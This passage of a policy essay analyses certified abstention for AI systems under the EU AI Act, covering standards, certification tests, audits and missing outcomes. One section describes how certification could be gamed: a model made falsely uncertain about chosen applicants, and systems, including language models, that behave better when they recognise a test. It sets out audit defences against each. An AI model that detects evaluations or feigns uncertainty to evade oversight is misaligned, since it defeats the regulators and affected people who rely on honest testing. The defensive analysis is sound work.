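The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover risk management, human oversight and accuracy, among other subjects, according to its *General FAQ*. Providers that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of the last quarter of 2026 for the standards. By July 2026 the standard on quality management had appeared, but those on risk management, transparency and human oversight were still drafts,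 according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* lists January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard.

Work on uncertainty is at an earlier stage. An ISO/IEC project, TS 25223, is meant to give guidance and requirements for measuring uncertainty in AI systems. BSI, the British standards body, lists planned clauses on terms, applications, methods and requirements. In May 2026 the project was still at the stage it had reached in August 2024. A separate international standard on measuring classifier performance is in development and could prescribe how to report a risk-coverage curve. Both projects concern measurement methods, so regulators may still have to choose the permitted error rate after the standards are finished.

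### Accuracy for "specific persons"

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that the Act already requires more than performance averages. They cite Article 13 and Annex IV, on technical documentation, which both refer to performance for specific persons. But their quotations omit the next few words. The European Commission's copy of Annex IV says "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could probably comply by reporting results for groups. Article 13 also requires the information only "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues concede that the Act gives no criteria for choosing which individuals to assess.

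Their proposed measure starts from the fact that many models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular person. The provider trains a large set of such models and has them all classify the same loan applicant. If n₁ of them approve the loan and n₀ refuse it, the conflict ratio is

c = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀).

The conflict ratio c is 0.25 for 150 approvals and 50 refusals, and it can be at most 0.5. A bank that sent applicants with a high conflict ratio to a loan officer would have an abstention rule.

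The result depends on how the provider builds the set of models. In a test that predicted employment from US census data, models trained on the same sample disagreed less than models trained on varied samples. A provider that changed only the model's settings would therefore understate the conflict. Frohnapfel and colleagues counted a model as comparable if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's 77.6%, so some of the disagreement may come from less accurate models.

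All 200 models can also agree and be wrong about the same person, because they can learn the same misleading shortcut. The conflict ratio is therefore another confidence score and can't guarantee an error rate for an individual applicant.

### The right to human intervention

EU data protection law already gives some people access to a human decision, however confident the model is. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Where a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision lawful, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The rule may therefore still apply when a lender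 refers a doubtful applicant to a loan officer who then follows the score.

This right and a duty to abstain catch different mistakes. A confidence threshold won't stop a model from wrongly refusing a loan when the model is confident, but the applicant can ask for a person to review the decision. The right is of little use for a missed diagnosis, because a patient whose X-ray the software wrongly clears has no reason to complain until the disease progresses.

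### Aviation's operating domain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers of machine-learning systems for evidence that their models will work on new data. Aviation Today (2021) quotes the agency as saying the main challenge is "providing guarantees" that training on samples will generalize to "unseen operational data". EASA's approach, called learning assurance, covers the learning process and whether the data are complete and representative. EASA (2024) extended its guidance to systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight. Under the Omnibus, future aviation rules on AI safety components must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account.

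*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) explains that learning assurance depends on a defined operational domain. For a camera system that finds the runway, the domain might specify altitude, daylight and visibility. For a hospital's X-ray model, it could specify adult patients, front-view images and a list of scanners, and the model would have to decline anything else. An aircraft can measure its altitude, but a hospital's patients can gradually change while every listed condition is still met.

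### Levy and Perl's pass-or-fail test

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want to borrow aviation's numerical limits as well. A critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour. In their proposal, an authority would fix an acceptable failure probability, δ, for each use of AI. (This δ is a limit on failures, not the chance that a guarantee is wrong.) The authority would also fix an input domain, ε, which is the range of small variations the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer would then run this test:

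1. Draw random inputs from one category, such as images of pedestrians, and keep those the model classifies correctly.
2. Make many altered copies of each image within ε, and record the highest confidence the model gives to a wrong answer for each copy.
3. Check whether these values follow a bell curve, transforming them if necessary.
4. Use the curve to calculate the probability that an altered copy would be misclassified.
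5. Average the results over all the images and use Hoeffding's inequality to get an upper bound. The system passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

The first half of the proposal has the advantage of separating the political choice of a failure rate from the technical test. The authority must state its choice publicly before anyone sees the results. The test also works without access to the model's internals.

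The test measures stability, not accuracy, because the first step removes every image the model gets wrong. In the running example, the seven misread scans would be removed before testing began. A model that was wrong on half of all patients could pass if small changes to the image never altered its correct answers.

The bell curve is also a weak basis for claims about rare failures. Suppose one altered copy in 10,000 causes a failure and the confidence values for the rest follow a bell curve closely. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 90% chance of containing no failures. The failure rate estimated from the fitted curve could then be one in a billion when the true rate is 100,000 times higher. Levy and Perl cite a test with typing errors in text, where the method estimated a language model's stability at 94.44% and the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for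 ordinary purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion.

Their example, an automatic braking system, shows how demanding such a target is. They adopt one in a billion with 99% confidence, and note that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size in advance. They don't print the number. For a margin no larger than δ, it is

n = ln(100) / (2δ²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images,

even if the model never fails. The target is also a rate per hour, while the test measures failures per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If images failed independently at one in a billion each, there would be at least one failure in about one hour in 9,000. Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept, and it includes no test results.

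Levy and Perl acknowledge some of the limits. The certificate doesn't cover fairness or inputs outside ε. It also doesn't cover a hospital whose patients are older than before, because altering existing scans doesn't create new kinds of patient. If the values don't follow a bell curve, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing ε until they do, so what the authority certifies would depend partly on statistical convenience.

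A regulator could still choose a limit publicly but replace the test with the binomial bound on real answered cases. This would count ordinary mistakes and wouldn't require assuming a bell curve. It couldn't establish an error rate of one in a billion either, since that would take about three billion answers without an error. But few medical or financial uses need such a strict limit.

### The contents of a duty to abstain

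A legal duty would have to specify at least nine things:

1. Population: the people or documents the certificate covers, the equipment, and the exact version of the model. The model must decline everything else.
2. Definition of error: what counts as a wrong answer, and who establishes the right one.
3. Risk limit: the maximum selective risk and, where the condition is rare, the minimum share of true cases that the system must catch.
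4. Confidence level: how sure the regulator must be that the limit holds, with the statistical test and sample size fixed in advance.
5. Minimum answer rate.
6. Groups: those for which the limit must hold separately.
7. Fallback: who decides the declined cases, how quickly, and the highest acceptable error rate for people and model together.
8. Recheck: how many answers experts must verify, how often, and which result stops the model from answering.
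9. Expiry: the date or event that ends the certificate.

The minimum sample size can be calculated once someone has chosen the limit, the confidence level and the groups. The other entries are decisions about medicine, lending or law. The table fills in the list for three uses, with invented figures.

| Entry | Clearing normal chest X-rays | Approving consumer loans | Discarding documents in a lawsuit |
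|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults at one hospital, listed scanners | One lender's applicants for small loans | All documents collected for one case |
| Error | Cleared X-ray with a finding that two of three radiologists would act on | Approved borrower defaults within 12 months | Discarded document that a senior lawyer judges relevant |
| Risk limit | 1%, and at least 98% of abnormal X-rays go to a radiologist | 3% | 1.5%, and recall of at least 75% |
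| Confidence level | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Minimum answer rate | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| Groups | Two sexes, three age bands | Sex, age, ethnicity | Languages and file types |
| Fallback | Radiologist, within a day | Loan officer, who doesn't see the score | Lawyers read the document |
| Recheck | 100 cleared X-rays a month | Defaults and answer rates, monthly | One random sample before handover |
| Expiry | One year, or a new model or scanner | One year, or a new model or type of loan | When new documents arrive |

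A hospital can fill in most of its column, because radiologists can establish the right answers within weeks. Checking each group separately takes the most data. If the 5% chance of failure is split among five groups, each group needs 459 cleared X-rays without an error. Each patient counts toward one sex and one of three age bands, so the hospital needs at least 1,377 cleared X-rays in total. If the software clears 12% of X-rays, the hospital needs about 11,500 past X-rays, and more if the age bands are uneven. Showing that at least 98% of abnormal X-rays go to a radiologist takes another 149 abnormal ones, all of which the software must have referred. With the betting method, the monthly recheck would need about two months to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3.5%.

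Error is harder for the lender to define because refused applicants have no repayment record. The model in the table may therefore only approve an applicant or refer them to a loan officer, so the lender eventually sees the outcome of every automated answer. The lender still cannot detect wrongful refusals by loan officers unless it makes some loans at random.

Even for approvals, the evidence is old by the time the lender has it. If 40 of 2,000 approved borrowers default within a year, the binomial bound is 2.6%, which meets the limit. But if the lender made those loans over one year and then waited another year for the outcomes, the oldest loans are two years old. The bound also assumes that defaults are independent, but a recession can cause thousands at once.

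Some checks don't require outcomes, so a lender can run them years before it knows who defaulted. Bellotti and Zhao suggest comparing the size of prediction sets between groups. A lender can also compare answer rates, and a group it refers unusually often deserves investigation. Lenders often have no record of ethnicity, but the Omnibus gives them a legal basis to process such data to detect bias in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary.

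Document review is the easiest of the three to certify statistically. The archive is fixed, so a random sample represents it and there is no later population to account for. If a sample of 2,000 discarded documents contains 20 relevant ones, the binomial upper bound on the relevant share is just under 1.5%. The risk limit is hard to set because one missed email can decide a case. The AI Act wouldn't impose the duty, since its high-risk list covers systems that assist judges but not software that the parties' lawyers use to search documents. A judge would have to impose it in each case.

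### Mandate, disclosure or liability

The argument for a mandate is strongest where the people affected by a model's errors have no say in which model is used. A patient may not know that software cleared their X-ray. Levy and Perl add that an official limit forces a public debate about how much failure is acceptable, a question developers otherwise settle privately when they set a threshold.

However, a mandate can do harm if the fallback is worse than the model, as a strict limit on IDx-DR might have done. The regulator can compare the limit for each use with what people achieve before setting it, and can also limit the total error rate. This is a good approach in principle, but a small clinic would have too few cases to make the comparison. Clinics would have to pool their evidence, which again raises the question of whether one clinic's results apply to another.

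Disclosure would avoid the need for a national limit. Manufacturers would publish risk-coverage curves with confidence bounds, sample sizes and results by group, and each hospital would choose its own threshold. A rural clinic with no radiologist might reasonably accept more errors than a teaching hospital. The Act's existing duty to declare accuracy could cover these curves if a standard defined their format.

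A published curve may not hold for a hospital's own patients, but the hospital can check by testing its chosen threshold on new local cases. That test doesn't help people whose interests differ from the buyer's. A bank loses much more money when a borrower defaults than when it wrongly refuses an applicant, so it may choose a threshold that suits itself and not the applicant.

Liability would make developers pay for the harm their models cause. The developer of a diagnostic model would then have a reason to make it abstain whenever the expected compensation for a wrong diagnosis exceeds the cost of a referral. This is Chow's rule with compensation as the penalty for error, so no regulator has to estimate the penalty. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury and damage to property but not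 purely financial losses, so an applicant who was wrongly refused a loan couldn't use it.

A patient would also struggle to prove that one wrong answer came from a defective model, since even a sound model makes some errors. A mandate would make this easier. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question, so a patient could rely on evidence that the model had exceeded its legal limit. Levy and Perl suggest that a certified failure rate could become a legal benchmark, though they leave the details to others. If meeting the limit were a complete defence, patients harmed by the errors it permits would get nothing, so legislators would have to decide separately who compensates them.

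A mandate is realistic for chest X-rays because a hospital can check the answers while the certificate is still current. For credit, regular disclosure of answer rates and defaults by group would be a better first step, because a lender can't check the answers in that time. In a lawsuit, the judge can already order a sample and penalize a party that refuses to provide one.

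## How certified abstention could be manipulated, and how it can be audited

A mandate, a published risk-coverage curve and a court-ordered sample all depend on tests that the company being tested often helps to design. The company can choose favorable test cases. If it tests at a hospital with few hard scans and sells to one with many, like the two in the earlier example, its model could meet a 2% limit in testing and exceed it in use. The company can also try many thresholds and report the best one, and the statistical corrections for this work only if it discloses every attempt. Finally, it can choose which people its model is "unsure" about, because abstentions don't count as errors.

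### Checking whether the doubt is genuine

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a lender could make a model unsure about chosen applicants while keeping it accurate. The lender could then put those applicants through a slow manual review until many gave up, without formally refusing anyone. A ceiling on selective risk wouldn't expose this, because selective risk only counts errors on cases the model decides, and the model abstains on all of these applicants.

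The proposed defence is to check the model's calibration. An auditor sorts reference cases into bands by the model's stated confidence, then compares the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. A model that states 60% confidence where it is right 94% of the time is more doubtful than its record justifies. The usual summary is the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summing over the bands,

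where n_b is the number of cases in band b and N is the total. The audit is stricter than this average, because it requires the gap in every band to be within a published tolerance.

Companies rarely want to show an auditor their model, so the method uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It works like this:

1. The lender commits to its model, which works like a digital seal and prevents it from swapping the model during the audit.
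2. It runs the sealed model on every reference case and proves that the confidence scores came from that model.
3. It proves that it put each case in the right band and added up the totals correctly.
4. It proves that every band is within the tolerance. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

To protect real applicants, the lender would also have to prove that the same sealed model produced their scores.

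The table compares honest models with altered ones in three of the tests.

| Prediction | Accuracy, honest and altered | Overall calibration error, honest and altered | Gap in the affected band | Proof time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9%, 2.9% | 11.4% | 0.42 seconds |
| Income above $50,000 | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1%, 2.3% | 9.2% | 0.73 seconds |
| Age from a photograph | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7%, 17.3% | 32.9% | 333 seconds |

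Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a realistic tolerance for the overall error might be 1% to 3%. At 3%, the altered loan and income models would both pass, so the auditor has to look at individual bands. Each band needs plenty of cases, because in a band of 50 where the model is right 70% of the time, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 6.5 points.

For the loan model, checking all 9,000 reference cases would take about an hour on a laptop and require sending 25 gigabytes of data. For the photographs, checking 4,741 cases would take an estimated 18 days and six terabytes of data transfer, so the method is currently practical only for small models.

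The audit also depends heavily on the reference data. Suppose a band contains 100 ordinary applicants, for whom the model is right 60% of the time, and 100 targeted ones, for whom it is right 94% of the time. If the stated confidence is 60% for everyone, the gap between accuracy and stated confidence is 17 points. If the reference data include only 10 of the targeted applicants, the gap shrinks to 3 points and could be mistaken for ordinary error. Rabanser and colleagues found the same weakness when they removed targeted cases from the reference data in their tests. An auditor who collects the data independently can prevent the lender from leaving people out, but this costs more than using the lender's own records.

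A failed audit doesn't prove dishonesty, because models are often miscalibrated by accident. A model can also pass and still treat groups unfairly. If a lender never collected good data on young applicants, its model's uncertainty about them would be genuine, and the model could pass while referring most of them to manual review. The regulator would therefore still need to compare answer rates between groups.

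### Declaring the mix of cases

The calibration check doesn't stop a company from testing on easy cases. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, addresses this and four other problems. The proposal replaces a general certificate with a "conformance claim", which has eight parts:

1. the exact configuration of the system, identified by a digital fingerprint
2. the declared mix of cases
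3. the maximum failure rate
4. the permitted chance of certifying a system that exceeds it
5. the permitted chance of a false alarm in later monitoring
6. the number of cases after which the claim expires
7. the fallback
8. the decision policies the system may follow

The claim is that the failure rate on the declared mix is below the maximum. It doesn't include a minimum answer rate, so a regulator who used it for abstention would have to add one. In most of the examples, the maximum is 5%, the chance of a false certificate is at most 2.5%, and a system passes if it fails on no more than 11 of 400 test cases. All of the evidence comes from deVadoss's simulations of companies and systems, so the results show what follows from the assumptions, not how real companies would react.

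To discourage false declarations, a regulator compares the declared mix with the cases the system later receives. Each real case adds a penalty of

S = Σ (q_j − 1{the case is of type j})², summing over the types,

where q_j is the declared share of type j and 1{ } equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. On average, the penalty equals the squared distance between the declared and real mixes, plus an amount that doesn't depend on the declaration. It is therefore lowest when the company declares the true mix.

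Suppose 30% of a hospital's scans are hard and the manufacturer declares 5%. The squared distance between the declared and true shares of hard and easy scans is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. If the regulator sets the penalty by multiplying this distance by ten times the certificate's value, the penalty is 1.25 times that value. But if the manufacturer declares 28%, the penalty is only 0.8% of the certificate's value, and the manufacturer gains if the false declaration raises its chance of passing by more than 0.8 percentage points. deVadoss proves that no finite penalty removes every incentive to misreport, though a larger penalty limits how much excess failure a false declaration can hide.

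In 421 of 500 simulated cases, the system's true failure rate was above the limit. Without a penalty, these systems got a certificate 46% of the time. With a multiplier of five, the rate fell to 1.2%, and with ten it fell to 0.2%, the same as under honest declarations.

As written, though, the penalty also charges honest companies. A manufacturer that correctly declares 30% hard scans would pay an average of 0.42 before the multiplier and 4.2 times the value of the certificate after it, so the manufacturer would never apply. The regulator could fix this by charging only for the squared distance between the declared and observed mixes, which leaves the incentive to tell the truth unchanged. It would also need to replace "hard", which hospitals don't record, with types that someone can record without knowing the diagnosis, such as age and scanner model.

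### Drawing the audit secretly from live cases

A system can also behave better when it recognizes a test. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites Volkswagen's "dieselgate" scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. deVadoss points to evidence that language models can also behave differently when they infer that someone is evaluating them.

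The proposed remedy is a sealed audit. Before the first case arrives, the auditor randomly selects upcoming cases, such as 400 of the next 10,000, and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list, which keeps it secret and prevents the auditor from changing it later. Experts check the selected cases after the system has handled them, and the auditor then reveals the list. Because the system can't identify the selected cases, its failure rate on them matches its failure rate in use, apart from chance variation. For a model that abstains, the list should include declined cases, so the same sample also measures the answer rate and the fallback's mistakes.

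deVadoss calculated what happens when a system's true failure rate is 6%, just above the limit, and the system avoids 60% of its usual failures on any test case it recognizes. If it recognizes every test case, it gets a false certificate 74% of the time. If it recognizes half, the figure is 9%, and with a sealed audit it is 0.2%.

Only an auditor with access to live cases can do this check. Outside researchers usually see only a system's inputs and outputs, according to Vadlamani and colleagues, whereas regulators may get logs or the model itself. The people who check the cases must also be independent of the company, and the system must not be able to detect their checks. deVadoss leaves two problems unsolved. A company that controls the checking can falsify the result, and introducing a system can change the mix of cases it receives. Once a hospital installs X-ray software, for example,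 its doctors might start sending difficult patients straight to a radiologist.

### Resubmitting a system that failed

A company whose system fails can adjust it slightly and try again. If a system is exactly at the limit and has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, it has a 71% chance of earning at least one certificate in 24 attempts.

deVadoss compares three ways of setting the permitted chance of a false certificate across attempts. The first halves it each time. The second uses the same 5% each time. The third, called α-investing, gives the company a budget that shrinks after each failure and grows after each pass. The table shows the results for simulated series of 24 submissions, in which 70% of the systems failed on 2% of cases and the rest were exactly at the 5% limit.

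| Rule | Acceptable systems certified | Series with a false certificate | False certificates as a share of all certificates (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Same level each time | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
| α-investing | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

Halving is very safe but soon makes it almost impossible for good systems to pass. In this simulation, the constant level did better than α-investing on all three measures, although deVadoss dismisses it because it guarantees nothing over repeated attempts. The argument for α-investing depends on companies behaving worse than the simulated ones. If a company submits only bad systems, one will eventually pass at a constant level, but under α-investing the company's budget will probably run out first.

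The regulator also has to apply the budget to the whole company. Otherwise a company could register one product under several names and get a fresh budget for each.

### The price of a guarantee for a small group

An audit of the average failure rate can miss a group for which the system fails often. In deVadoss's example, a system fails on 15% of cases from a group that makes up 1% of the total and on 2% of all others. The overall failure rate is 2.1%, so the system has an 85% chance of passing a 400-case audit with a 5% limit. With 1,600 cases it almost always passes, because a larger sample only makes the estimate of the overall rate more precise.

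If a share m of answered cases belongs to a group and the test requires n cases from that group, a random sample must contain about n/m answered cases. For a group that makes up 1% of answered cases, the minimum of 299 for a 1% ceiling becomes 299/0.01 = 29,900 answered cases. If the model answers 70% of cases, the sample must contain about 42,700 cases, including those the model declines to answer. A sample of that size would still include fewer than 299 answered cases from the group almost half the time, and it takes about 33,000 answered cases to be 95% sure of reaching 299.

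These are minimums. A model with half the permitted error rate needs 1,312 answered cases for about a two-in-three chance of passing, which for this group means 131,200 cases in total. For a 5% limit and a group with a true error rate of 2%, deVadoss's figure is 31,200 for an 80% chance of passing.

However, expert labels don't have to cost a hundred times as much. If the hospital's records show who belongs to the group, experts can label only the 299 scans from that group. But a hospital where the model answers 10,000 scans a year would still need three years to see that many people from the group. The regulator should also name the groups before anyone sees the results, because a company that chooses them afterwards can pick the ones its model serves well.

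### When withdrawing the model does more harm than good

A regulator may want to judge certified systems by the number of incidents they cause. deVadoss shows how this can mislead. Suppose a system's failure rate has risen to p₁, the fallback fails at a lower rate p_f, and using the fallback costs f per case, measured in units of one failure. Over T cases, withdrawing the system changes the total loss by

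T · [f − (p₁ − p_f)].

Withdrawal is worthwhile only if f is below the crossing point, p₁ − p_f. Counting only failures leaves out f, which makes withdrawal look worthwhile however large f is.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a wrong diagnosis does $50,000 of harm and a radiologist's reading costs $100, so f is 0.002. A hospital should then withdraw the software as soon as its error rate is more than 0.2 percentage points above the radiologists'. For small loans, a default might cost $5,000 and a manual review $250, so f is 0.05. If the model's error rate is 4% and the loan officers' is 2%, withdrawing the model prevents two errors per 100 applicants, which saves $10,000 but costs $25,000 in reviews, yet it would look like an improvement to anyone counting only incidents.

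In one of deVadoss's simulations, the failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 cases. A monitor that switched to the fallback cut failures from 220 to 41. Total loss was the same with and without the monitor at a fallback cost of 0.19 (0.20 − 0.01), and at a fallback cost of 0.20 it was higher with the monitor.

The distortion is worse if incident reports also omit the fallback's mistakes, because abstention then looks better even when people make more errors than the model did. Reports should therefore include the number of declined cases, the consequences of declining them, and how often the fallback got them wrong.

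### Auditing without a fixed schedule

A certificate based on one sample says little about next year's cases. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, keep checking for as long as the system runs. An expert reviews every decision with a confidence score below a threshold and spot-checks a random share γ of the others. After each error that the expert finds, the threshold changes by

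η · (1 − π − α)/π,

where π is the probability that the expert would review that decision, α is the share of errors allowed to escape review, and η is the step size. With γ at 5% and α at 10%, an error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 17η, because it stands for about 19 others that nobody checked. An error found in routine review lowers it by 0.1η.

The expected share of the model's errors that escaped review differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n after n errors. This holds for any sequence of cases, even if the data shift or the system adapts to earlier audits. If η and γ are both 0.05, the bound is 40/n, so it takes 800 errors to guarantee that the expected share is within five percentage points of α. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would make 800 errors in about 80,000 cases. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare and propose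 a different error measure for such cases.

Their target also differs from selective risk. Letting 10% of errors escape could mean 6 or 20 wrong answers in 1,000 cases, depending on how many errors the model makes. They assume that the expert always corrects a mistake, but the clinicians and volunteers in the earlier experiments often failed to do so.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible audit. The auditor looks for any group that makes up at least 5% of cases and on which the system's accuracy falls below a set minimum. The auditor can choose each case based on earlier results and stop at any time, and the chance of wrongly reporting a failure stays below 5%. The method uses the same kind of bet as the monitors that detect shifts.

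They tested this on a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. When the required minimum was 83% agreement, the auditing program learned to concentrate on the weak categories. An auditor who already suspected the worst category and bet on its true accuracy would need 17 to 23 answers on average to prove a failure. Samples this small can prove only large failures, and monitoring a 1% ceiling takes far more answers.

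Passing a system takes longer than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can meaningfully pass a system before the auditor has used a preset number of cases. Even then, a pass means only that this particular auditor didn't find a failure. In the paper's simulations, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a serious weakness, so a company that can choose its auditor has a reason to choose a poor one.

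### Outcomes that arrive late

All of these audits depend on knowing the right answers, which may come long after the decisions. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this interval a "blind period". For card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they didn't make.

Solozobov used about 590,000 card transactions to simulate delays of 30 to 180 days in receiving outcomes. Monitoring the inputs and the model's scores detected every artificial change in the mix of transactions, but none of the changes that affected only which transactions were fraudulent, as the proofs about concept shift predict. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to cause the second kind of change, because it lets them imitate normal purchases. A regulator could limit how many decisions a model may make before the first outcomes arrive.

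### Outcomes that never arrive

Some outcomes stay missing no matter how long the auditor waits. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but nobody observes from outcomes that never occur. A patient whom no doctor examines still either has the disease or doesn't, but an applicant who never got a loan has no repayment record to find.

Testing a medical model only on patients whom doctors chose to examine can give a badly wrong estimate of how well it works. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive test, to predict from electrocardiograms who would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Among catheterized patients, the models ranked someone who needed the procedure above someone who didn't 74% to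 77% of the time. Among untested patients, they ranked someone who went on to have a major cardiovascular event above someone who didn't only 38% to 48% of the time, worse than guessing.

This is probably because doctors send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterization only when something else alarms them, such as severe symptoms. A normal ECG can then be a sign of disease among tested patients, and a model learns this false pattern. The model trained to detect unstable angina, which often leaves no trace on an ECG, performed worst. Among untested patients, 34.3% of the tenth it rated safest had a major event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated most at risk.

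The two groups had different outcome measures, which could account for some of the decline. But a model trained on blocked arteries, which do show up on an ECG, ranked the same untested patients correctly 71% of the time. A certificate based on catheterized patients could be statistically valid but dangerous in an emergency department. Schubert and colleagues recommend also evaluating models on untested patients, using later events such as heart attacks and deaths. A hospital can have radiologists re-read a random sample of cleared X-rays, but it can't justify an invasive heart test just to audit a model.

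For loans, an auditor can sometimes only set limits on the lender's error rate, because no one observes whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. If all 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, the lender made 30 wrong decisions, or 3%. If all 400 would have repaid, it made 430, or 43%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) warns that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can therefore mislead a regulator applying Article 15 of the AI Act.

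An auditor can still reach some conclusions without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, the auditor can sometimes construct an alternative rule that is more accurate for two groups and no less fair, whatever the refused applicants would have done. To get exact figures, the auditor has to assume that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded features would repay equally often. That assumption fails if loan officers acted on something that isn't in the records, such as an impression from an interview.

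Missing outcomes also weaken the calibration check that guards against false uncertainty. If a model declines young applicants and loan officers then refuse most of them, few will have a repayment record, so the reference data will contain too few of the people the check is meant to protect. Retraining can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model learns only from accepted people, so its training data contains only successes and it moves to an extreme setting.

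The lender could collect the missing repayment data by approving a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. For 300 loans of $1,000 with a 20% default rate, the lost principal would be at most $60,000, which a large lender could treat as a cost of the audit. For mortgages, the same experiment could cost millions and leave some borrowers without a home.
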